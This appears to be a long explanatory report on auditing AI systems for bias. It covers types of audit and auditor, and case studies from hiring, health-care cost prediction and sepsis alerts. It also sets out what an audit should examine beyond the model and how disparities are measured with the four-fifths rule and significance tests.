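# Auditing AI systems for bias: what an audit should cover, who should carry it out, and how monitoring works after deployment

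## What is a bias audit, and who carries one out?

In a bias audit, an auditor systematically checks whether an AI system treats groups of people differently, and judges the result against stated criteria. The system might rank job applicants, pick out welfare claims for investigation or predict which patients need extra care. The auditor usually compares protected groups, which are defined by characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination.

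People who audit AI systems disagree about what counts as an audit. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines one narrowly, as an assessment of a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias in the data or in the resulting decisions. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, which covers any independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, provided its purpose is to hold someone accountable. An employee of the company can count as independent if they work outside the team that built the system. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) requires an audit to be external, with the auditor repeatedly querying the system from outside and drawing conclusions from its outputs. Taken literally, that requirement would exclude much of what technology companies call auditing.

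*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, sets stricter conditions for what counts as an audit. The auditors must be independent, follow a standard, and examine the system as a whole. Much of the literature does not meet these conditions. More than half of the documents in the review do not specify an auditor's role, and the collection contains more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities. The looser usage of "audit" is still more common in practice, so anyone who hears that a product "passed an audit" needs to find out who did the work and against which criteria.

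### Benchmarks, impact assessments and certificates

A benchmark test scores a model on a fixed set of problems. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), classes this as performance testing, which measures a system against quantitative requirements set in advance. Benchmark results can be evidence in a bias audit, but the auditor has to judge a particular system, and a model that scores well on a standard test may still do badly on the people an employer screens. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes one type of audit as an extension of benchmark testing that focuses on whether a system continues to work reliably after deployment.

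An impact assessment is an attempt to predict how a system will affect equality, human rights or privacy, often before there is any behaviour to measure. Audits usually take place once a system is in use, though the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) notes that an audit can form part of an impact assessment.

In certification, an independent body attests that a product, person or organisation has met a standard. What a certificate shows depends on which of these it covers. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) point out in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's governance processes and paperwork, not how its deployed systems behave. A firm could therefore hold the certificate and still use a badly biased hiring tool.

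### A hiring example

Suppose an employer uses a screening tool to choose whom to interview. One hundred people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 in each group could do the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who could do the job | 50 | 50 |
| Applicants the tool selects | 50 | 30 |
| Suitable people among those selected | 40 | 25 |
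| Unsuitable people among those selected | 10 | 5 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 5 of 50 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 25 of 50 = 50% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome, here an interview. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom the tool wrongly selects. The false negative rate is the share of suitable people whom it wrongly rejects. Group B fares worst on this last measure, since the tool rejects 50% of its suitable applicants, compared with 20% of group A's. The tool is right about 150 of the 200 applicants, but this overall accuracy of 75% does not show the difference between the groups.

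A "positive" result means that the tool has detected what it is looking for, which may not be good for the person concerned. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recounts how ProPublica's journalists analysed a score that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They found that it produced false positives, the harmful mistake in this case, at higher rates for Black defendants than for white ones.

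Auditors rarely have the data in the second row of the table, which is the ground truth, the real outcome used to check a prediction. An employer finds out how well the people it hired did, but never learns whether those it rejected would have done well. We know that the tool missed 25 capable people in group B only because the example is made up. Selection rates require only the tool's decisions and each applicant's group. This is one reason hiring audits use them so much, often as a ratio between groups (here 30/50, or 0.6).

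### Three meanings of "bias"

Statisticians call an estimate biased when it is systematically too high or too low. A tool that underrates every applicant by ten points is biased in this sense, even though it treats all groups alike.

A group disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors, such as the gap between 50% and 30% above. It can arise without any error. If a job requires a nursing licence, and 60 applicants from one group have the licence but only 30 from the other do, a tool that makes no errors will select the groups at different rates. Whether that is unjust depends on why fewer people in one group have the licence, which the tool's output does not show.

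Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion that depends on the jurisdiction, whether the law protects the characteristic in question, and what justification the employer can offer. It takes two main forms. Rejecting a woman because she is a woman is called disparate treatment in the US and direct discrimination in Britain. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than another, as a minimum height for warehouse staff excludes more women than men. Such a rule is unlawful if the employer cannot justify it by the needs of the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The US Supreme Court set out this doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and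 the company could not show that they were related to job performance.

Software fits the second pattern easily, because a tool with no field for race or sex can still rely on something that correlates with them. The two doctrines can also conflict, because correcting an unequal effect may require treating groups differently. Frida Polli, then chief executive of the hiring-software company pymetrics, told the interviewers for *Who Audits the Auditors?* that a firm which adjusted its algorithm for combinations of characteristics "might run afoul of disparate treatment law", since such a combination is not a protected class.

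### From paired applicants to face analysis

Software audits grew out of field experiments on people. According to Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), an interview with the audit researcher Danaé Metaxa, social scientists began testing in the 1960s whether American employers and lenders were obeying the new civil rights laws. In the classic design, a pair of people with the same income and references, one Black and one white, ask a landlord about the same flat, and each records the answer. One pair proves little, since the flat may have been let between the two enquiries, but a consistent difference in the answers over hundreds of pairs is hard to explain by chance.

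Employers can be tested on paper. In a 2004 study that Metaxa and colleagues treat as the model of the type, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés under white-sounding or Black-sounding names. The white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks, and the gap was much the same across industries. The design has a great advantage: because the researchers make the qualifications equal themselves, they need no ground truth about who would have been good at the job. It also comes closer than a comparison of selection rates to catching disparate treatment, as only the name changes. (Names can suggest social class as well as race, so the inference is not perfectly clean.)

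The same approach works on a computer system, and rivals of American Airlines used a version of it early on. They noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from the results in SABRE, the booking software that American had developed for travel agents, and they compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias". American's president had readily admitted that the company built the system to favour its own flights.

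Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, used the method to study race again after a search for her own name produced an advertisement falsely suggesting that she had an arrest record. She collected the advertisements that Google served for more than 2,000 real people's names. They were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name was typical of Black people. She could not tell why from her data. Advertisers might have targeted those names, or Google's software might have learned from users' clicks which wording attracted more of them. Outside auditors often have good evidence of a disparity but can only guess at its cause.

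*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, did more than any other study to establish the idea of a bias audit in AI. They tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, labelled by gender and skin type. Overall, the products were right roughly 88% to 94% of the time, but the error rate never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Comparing results by gender alone or skin type alone would have understated that gap.

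Unlike the résumé experiment, this study measured errors, so it needed a ground truth, which the researchers supplied through their labels. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found three later audits that adapted the design to commercial face and speech services in India. All three reported that the services performed much worse on Indian faces and voices.

### An audit from inside the company

Outside auditors usually start work after a system has caused harm, and they often see only its outputs. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed a five-stage procedure that a company's own employees could carry out before launch. Most of the team, including Gebru, worked at Google. They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where a paper trail is routine, and they wanted the process to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

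| Stage | What happens | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors establish the system's purpose, the principles that apply to it and who might suffer harm | Ethical review of the use case; social impact assessment; the product team's requirements document and statement of principles |
| Mapping | Auditors trace who built what, interview them and begin a list of possible failures | Stakeholder map; maps of the system and its development; review of past design records; report on the interviews |
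| Artifact collection | Auditors gather the existing documentation and chase what is missing | Checklist; model cards (a model's intended uses and its performance by group); datasheets (how a dataset came about) |
| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the gravest risks | Results of adversarial tests; chart ranking each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Auditors compare the results with the principles, and the company decides whether to launch | Final risk analysis; mitigation plan; design history file; summary report |

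Auditors and engineers write the mitigation plan together. The design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, collects the documents from the earlier stages so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions.

Raji and colleagues apply the audit stages to two imaginary products. The first is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Through interviews and a list of possible failures, the auditors find that it may not work for people with autism or people from cultures where it isn't usual to smile for photographs. The dataset's records also show that 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. The remedy is more varied training data and a smile trigger that stays off until the customer opts in. The second product screens reports of child abuse, where a false positive may break up a family and a false negative may leave a child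 dead, and the sensible outcome of the audit might be to cancel the project.

These are illustrations, and the paper offers no evidence that companies which follow the procedure end up with fairer systems. It also doesn't specify how close to equal the error rates of two groups must be, which is the first thing an engineer would ask. The auditors work for the same company as the people whose work they examine. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and regard internal audits as one part of a larger system of checks.

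### The auditors

*Who Audits the Auditors?* classifies auditors by their relationship to the organisation they audit. First-party auditors are the organisation's own staff. They have the best access and can press for changes, but the public seldom sees their findings. In a rare exception, news broke in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

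Second-party auditors are contractors, and their access depends on the contract. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two academics hired by pymetrics, examined the company's code and tested it on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA, working for HireVue, another seller of candidate-screening software, relied on documents and interviews. Researchers objected in an open letter when pymetrics promoted its audit as "third-party", although the company had paid for it and some of its employees were co-authors. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit's results, and the company required readers of the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

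Third-party auditors have no contract with the organization they audit. They include academics, journalists, campaign groups and some public bodies. They can publish freely, but often have only black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and observe outputs but can't see the model, its data or its code. Researchers don't all use these labels the same way. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract an internal auditor, which puts ORCAA in the same class as Amazon's own staff.

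The same study is the best attempt so far to describe the occupation. Its field scan identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work had some connection with algorithmic audits. Of the 152 who answered a survey, only 56 had ever taken part in an audit, and 90 of the respondents were in the United States. No first-party auditor reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. Just 12 people identified themselves as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party, so only the broad contrast deserves much weight. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools.

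DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms in the UK sold AI assurance, which includes advice, training and testing software as well as audits, and that they employed about 12,572 people. Nobody knows how many of these people audit for bias. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, and 225 were AI developers. Of the business leaders DSIT surveyed, 62% had heard of bias audits, while 94% had heard of performance testing.

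AI auditing is not yet a recognised profession. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that the quality of existing credentials is hard to establish, and that no body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues any of them. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade association techUK, reported in June 2026 that there was still no professional body and no agreement on the skills an auditor needs. A new consortium has a year to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and auditing is likely to be the first candidate for professional certification.

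Elsewhere, auditing hardly exists as an occupation. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who have an interest in the matter because their organisation, Eticas, sells audits, searched for published second- and third-party audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past decade, while researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

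## What should an audit examine besides the model?

The usual bias audit is narrow. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how the auditor picks one measure of disparity, calculates it on a test set and compares the result with a fixed threshold. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's.

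An auditor who examines only the model's calculation accepts everything the organisation decided before and after it. Someone chose what the tool should predict, which records to train it on, and the score at which a person gets help or comes under suspicion. A member of staff then acts on that score. A fuller audit covers the whole process, from the tool's purpose to appeals by people who think the result is wrong.

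### The purpose and the quantity predicted

An audit should compare what the organisation wants to achieve with what the tool predicts. The two often differ because databases rarely contain direct measures of qualities such as need or merit, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they care about. Design documents usually show what the proxy is. To check whether it is a good one (social scientists call this construct validity), the auditor needs separate data on the real goal.

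The best-documented failure comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

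The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health, which outside auditors almost never get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year.

The algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. The researchers instead compared the scores with patients' health. At the score that automatically identified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on who gets to see a doctor, but laboratory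 results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern.

This happened because patients do not always receive the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but the researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' own attitudes. They could not determine from their data how much each contributed. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

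The study's most quoted result is that the Black share of the patients automatically identified for help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that did not retrain the algorithm. The researchers replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, repeating the swap until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The higher figure therefore describes a hypothetical score with no racial gap in health. Later accounts blur this distinction. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), for example, presents the increase as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

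Obermeyer's team tested that change in a separate experiment. They trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different quantity, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Quantity predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
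| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, though it remained far below 46.5%. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme exists to save money.

The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers changed only the model's target, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. (The summary that *Science* printed with the paper overstates this by saying the change "eliminates" the bias.) The test used existing records, though, and the paper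 has no results from patients whom the revised model selected.

A hiring model can also be biased because of the outcome it is built to predict. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* gives the example of a model that predicts a salesperson's total sales, which may depend more on the quality of the leads they receive than on their ability. If managers give the best leads to people like themselves, the model will learn to prefer those people.

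### The training data

An auditor needs to know whose records the developer used, whose are missing and who decided what counted as a good outcome. The auditor can learn this from a history of the dataset, with counts for each group. Brookings recommends checking how the developer cleaned the data, including which records they dropped, how they filled in missing values and which categories they merged. Merging several small ethnic groups into "other", for instance, can hide a problem in one of them.

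A hiring model needs plenty of examples of successful employees from each group, not just a diverse pool of applicants. If a firm received 1,000 applications from women but hired only ten, its records contain very little about what a successful woman's application looks like. Ready-made components need checking too, because a tool that scores interview transcripts will carry over the errors of its speech-recognition software.

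Labels can be wrong even when the dataset is large and varied. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which trained a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. They also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, so the model was trained to recognise cases that doctors had already recognised.

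### Why accuracy belongs in a bias audit

A tool that picks applicants by lottery will, on average, select every group at the same rate. It would pass a test of selection rates and be useless. An auditor who measures only differences between groups can't tell such a tool from a good one. Accuracy also matters when there is a disparity, because an employer who wants to justify it has to show that the tool predicts something the job requires. (The same question arises for language models that screen résumés.)

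A poor tool can stay in use for years before anyone outside the company that made it measures its performance. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital published an independent test in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They used a definition of sepsis closer to the one federal agencies use and excluded scores that came after a clinician had already acted.

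Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised an alert for 18% of all patients but still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that they and Epic had defined sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition was not the clinically useful one. He did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis.

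These figures no longer apply to hospitals that have upgraded. Epic released a revised model in 2022, which can learn from each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the original model at all four. With the alert set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the revised version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

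Two other evaluations show how much such figures depend on the evaluator's choices. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three established definitions to 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The model and its scores were identical each time, but the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied a version without local training at three hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged the model by its peak score for each hospital stay. It fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged its predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse experiences.

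Wong and colleagues also ran what they call a fairness audit, by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with the underlying rate of sepsis, and they saw no major departures from that pattern. This is reassuring, but the audit has a large gap. It counts patients as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so it leaves out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the audit would not show it.

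### The cut-off

Most tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off that triggers action. An auditor should find out who chose it and why, then calculate the errors for each group at that cut-off and at plausible alternatives. A cut-off that nobody can explain, or that a hospital copied from the vendor's manual without testing, is a bad sign. In Wong and colleagues' study, catching 60% of sepsis cases required a cut-off of 14 at one health system and 37 at another.

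A single cut-off can also affect groups very differently. Tuttle and colleagues used a cut-off of 25, Epic's suggested starting point, and broke down the results by age.

| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays with sepsis | 54 | 445 | 550 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| Share of other stays wrongly flagged | 1% | 9% | 32% |

The model missed most of the young patients with sepsis and raised false alarms for nearly a third of the older patients without it. The result for young patients is imprecise because it is based on only 54 cases, but the difference in false alarms between the age groups is far too big to be chance. Differences by race were much smaller, and the model caught between 57% and 63% of cases in each group.

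It isn't obvious which age group this cut-off treats worse. Lowering it for younger patients would catch more of their sepsis but also cause more false alarms, and the hospital would be openly applying different rules by age. An auditor can explain these trade-offs, but the hospital has to decide whether to accept them.

### The staff who act on the output

Organisations often answer concerns about bias by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, so an audit should check whether staff catch the tool's mistakes. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that none of the government algorithms it examined took decisions independently and that staff were explicitly involved. The court also expected this involvement to shrink as the systems became more complex. Staff involvement alone doesn't show that mistakes are caught, so the auditor needs records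 of what the tool recommended and what staff did, broken down by group, along with interviews or observation.

Obermeyer and colleagues had records of doctors' enrolment decisions. Doctors received information about every patient above the 55th percentile of risk and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who were enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. Human review had not corrected the algorithm's bias, although administrative rules outside the doctors' control also affected enrolment.

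Staff can also make a tool perform worse by responding to it in reasonable ways, which an auditor who tested only the software would miss. At the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. Hospitals respond by letting staff mute alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing, probably because the mutes that followed early false alarms blocked later, correct alerts.

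### Effects on people and routes of appeal

An accurate tool may not help anyone. The auditor should look for evidence that people fare better with the tool than they did before it, and check which groups benefit. Such evidence is scarce. Hundreds of hospitals use the revised sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues did not study whether it saves lives.

An AI tool can be less biased than the process it replaced. Brookings cites a 2017 analysis of 28 studies, which found no change in American employers' discrimination against Black applicants over 25 years. A hiring tool with a modest disparity might be an improvement on that, but auditors can't judge this unless they compare the tool with the previous hiring process.

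Some harms do not appear in error rates. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that an agency may cut its costs by shifting work and delay onto applicants, who have to find documents, wait or appeal. They want auditors to count these burdens as part of the system's performance. Effects can also change after launch, so a single measurement soon goes out of date.

The auditor should find out whether people know that a tool was involved in a decision, can correct their data, and can appeal to an official with the power to reverse it. Written policy is weak evidence of this. Appeal records are better, and the auditor can also submit test appeals. A low number of appeals may mean that the tool makes few mistakes or that people don't know how to appeal. A successful appeal can also come too late, as when a tenant wins back a wrongly stopped housing benefit after losing the flat.

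### Should auditors question the goal itself?

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that if an audit begins after an institution has chosen its objective, the auditor may certify an unequal policy. They call this "bias laundering". Officials turn a political choice into a technical target, the auditor checks the system against that target, and the choice reaches the public with the auditor's approval. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, from ICLR Blogposts, similarly argues that fairness metrics describe an algorithm but leave out the inequalities of the world in which it operates.

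They propose a "power test" alongside the fairness test. The auditor would record who defined the problem, which alternatives were considered and what would happen without automation. The auditor would also establish who controls the data and the model, who benefits, who bears the errors and who can contest the result. They want public bodies' contracts to guarantee access to change logs and incident reports, and to let the agency drop a supplier without losing essential data. Affected communities would have a say in the objectives before launch. They would limit these requirements to systems with serious consequences, in areas such as work, welfare and policing, and build them into existing reviews.

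The health-care algorithm, their main example, only partly supports their argument. It shows that the choice of target can matter more than anything else in the model. But the researchers found the flaw by comparing scores with medical records, and asking who had chosen the target might not have exposed it. Predicting cost was standard practice. Even the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so the manufacturer could have reasonably defended its choice.

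One objection to auditing a tool's goal is that auditors may never agree on whether it is legitimate, even though two auditors with the same data should calculate the same false positive rate. An audit with open-ended criteria could fail a tool because the auditor dislikes the policy, or pass it because the paperwork is well written. Critics of industry share this worry. The AI Now Institute favours looking beyond technical tests, yet it describes the broader evaluations as "prone to vague and underspecified benchmarks". The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that audits without clear standards give false assurance, which benefits companies that have problems to hide.

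Ragnedda and Ruiu reply that auditors should not decide policy. They argue that the objective is already a policy choice, and that the audit should make that choice visible and identify who is responsible for it. Diakopoulos (2026) similarly argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits in general produce information that other people have to act on.

One test of this reply is whether two auditors with the same documents would give the same answer to each question. They should agree on who approved the target and when, whether the contract gives the agency access to change logs, and how long a successful appeal takes. They could also agree on how much delay falls on each group. They may disagree about whether that delay is fair, unless someone has set a limit in advance, and they may disagree about whether the agency should pursue the goal at all because their politics differ.

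Auditors can therefore use most of the power test if they rewrite it as questions of fact. Public auditors already work this way. The *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* from Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, includes questions about whether an organisation has defined ownership and applied it in practice, and whether it assesses the algorithm's risks at fixed intervals. The Netherlands Court of Audit advises agencies to document an algorithm's terms of reference and to settle liability in the contract when they buy one. INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* describes a joint guide by five national audit offices that treats project management and governance as sources of risk.

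An auditor should not pass or fail the system's goal itself. The auditor can report that a minister chose a harsh policy without considering alternatives, but someone else has to decide whether to change it. The audit report should therefore separate its verdicts from the questions it refers to those with the authority to decide them.

### A sample scope for a benefits-screening tool

In this hypothetical example, a government agency scores housing-benefit claims from 0 to 100 for the risk of overpayment. A score of 70 or more pauses the payment until an officer has investigated. The numerical limits in the one-page audit scope below are invented. A real agency should agree on limits with claimants' representatives before the auditor sees any results.

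| Object | Question | Evidence | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and target | Does the tool predict overpayment, or only which claims officers used to find suspicious? Who approved the target? | Design documents, minutes, definition of the training label | The label records past suspicion, or no named official approved it |
| Training data | Whose claims are missing? Did officers investigate some districts more than others? | Counts by group, district and year; data-cleaning rules | The developer cannot explain the gaps |
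| Accuracy | Does the tool find overpayments better than random checks do? | 4,000 randomly chosen claims that officers check whatever the score | In any large group, it does no better than chance |
| Cut-off | Why 70? What would 60 or 80 do to each group? | Error rates by group at all three scores | One group's false positive rate is over 1.25 times another's, with no recorded justification |
| Staff | Do officers notice when a score is wrong? | Case logs, observation, practice cases with false scores | Officers usually follow the false scores |
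| Effects | How long do people with correct claims go without money? | Payment records, interviews, figures from the previous system | The median pause exceeds 14 days in any group |
| Appeals | Can claimants see and correct their data, and reach someone who can restore payment? | Letters, appeal records, test appeals | Payment takes over 10 working days to resume after a successful appeal |
| Supplier | Can the agency obtain change logs, run its own tests and leave? | The contract | The contract rules out any of these |

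The auditor would refer one question to the minister without a verdict: should the agency stop anyone's payments before it has investigated?

The random sample is expensive, and it is the part an agency is most likely to cut. Without it, nobody can estimate how many overpayments the tool misses. Even 4,000 checks may not be enough. If 5% of claims involve an overpayment, the sample will contain about 200 overpayments, which is enough to compare women and men roughly, but auditors could learn little about a minority that makes up 3% of claimants.

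## How is a disparity measured, and at what level?

An auditor has to choose a measure of disparity and decide whose results to combine. Either choice can reverse the audit's conclusion. A tool can select two groups at equal rates but make more mistakes about one of them, and a vendor's results can look even across all its customers but uneven for particular jobs. Hiring audits, which mostly compare selection rates, are the easiest place to start.

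### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American employment discrimination law, and other federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, the agencies usually treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. In one example from the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*, an employer hires 48 of 80 White applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.5. If the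 agencies treated this as adverse impact, the employer would need evidence that its selection procedure is valid for the job.

The agencies call the rule a "rule of thumb" and don't apply it mechanically. In another of their examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, so the Black hiring rate is 0.75 times the White rate. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a White one, the Black rate would have been higher, at 20% against 18.75%. The agencies would not infer adverse impact from these numbers unless the pattern continued over time.

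Chance can easily push a fair tool below the four-fifths threshold. If a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection and 20 people apply from each of two groups, the impact ratio will fall below 0.8 about 46% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early statistical study, found that relying on the rule alone can produce large errors in both directions.

The rule can also miss a serious disparity. Suppose an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic White applicants. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.94 easily satisfies the rule. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would treat the policy as having an adverse impact. When nearly everyone passes, an auditor should compare rejection rates as well.

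### Testing for chance

Auditors often use a two-sample z-test to judge whether chance could explain a gap. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of applicants in the two groups, s₁ and s₂ their selection rates (with s₂ the higher), and p̂ the selection rate for both groups together:

p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₂ − s₁) ÷ √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator is roughly the size of gap that chance would typically produce if the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction only about 5% of the time.

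| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 0.91 | Large gap, but chance could explain it |
| 100 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 2.89 | Large gap, and chance is an unlikely explanation |
| 10,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 2.83 | Small gap, and chance is an unlikely explanation |

An auditor needs both figures because the ratio measures practical significance, meaning whether the gap is big enough to matter, while the z-test measures how easily chance could have produced it. A trivial gap becomes statistically significant if there are enough applicants, and a large, real gap doesn't if there are too few. Under the EEOC's regulations (2024), a gap too small to fail the four-fifths rule may still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not be adverse impact if the numbers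 are small or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

Passing or failing the four-fifths rule does not settle whether an employer has broken the law. Watkins, McKenna and Chen explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) that American courts give more weight to significance tests, though not consistently. A plaintiff also has to persuade the court that the comparison is right. If women say that Brooklyn's fire service discriminates against them, for example, the court might compare its firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Even if the plaintiff persuades the court, the employer may be able to justify the practice.

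Watkins and colleagues also found that popular fairness software had adopted an altered version of the rule, which compares each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose a tool selects 30% of White applicants, who are the majority, 35% of Black applicants and 50% of Asian applicants. Black applicants pass the software's version but fail the original rule, because their selection rate is 0.7 times that of Asian applicants.

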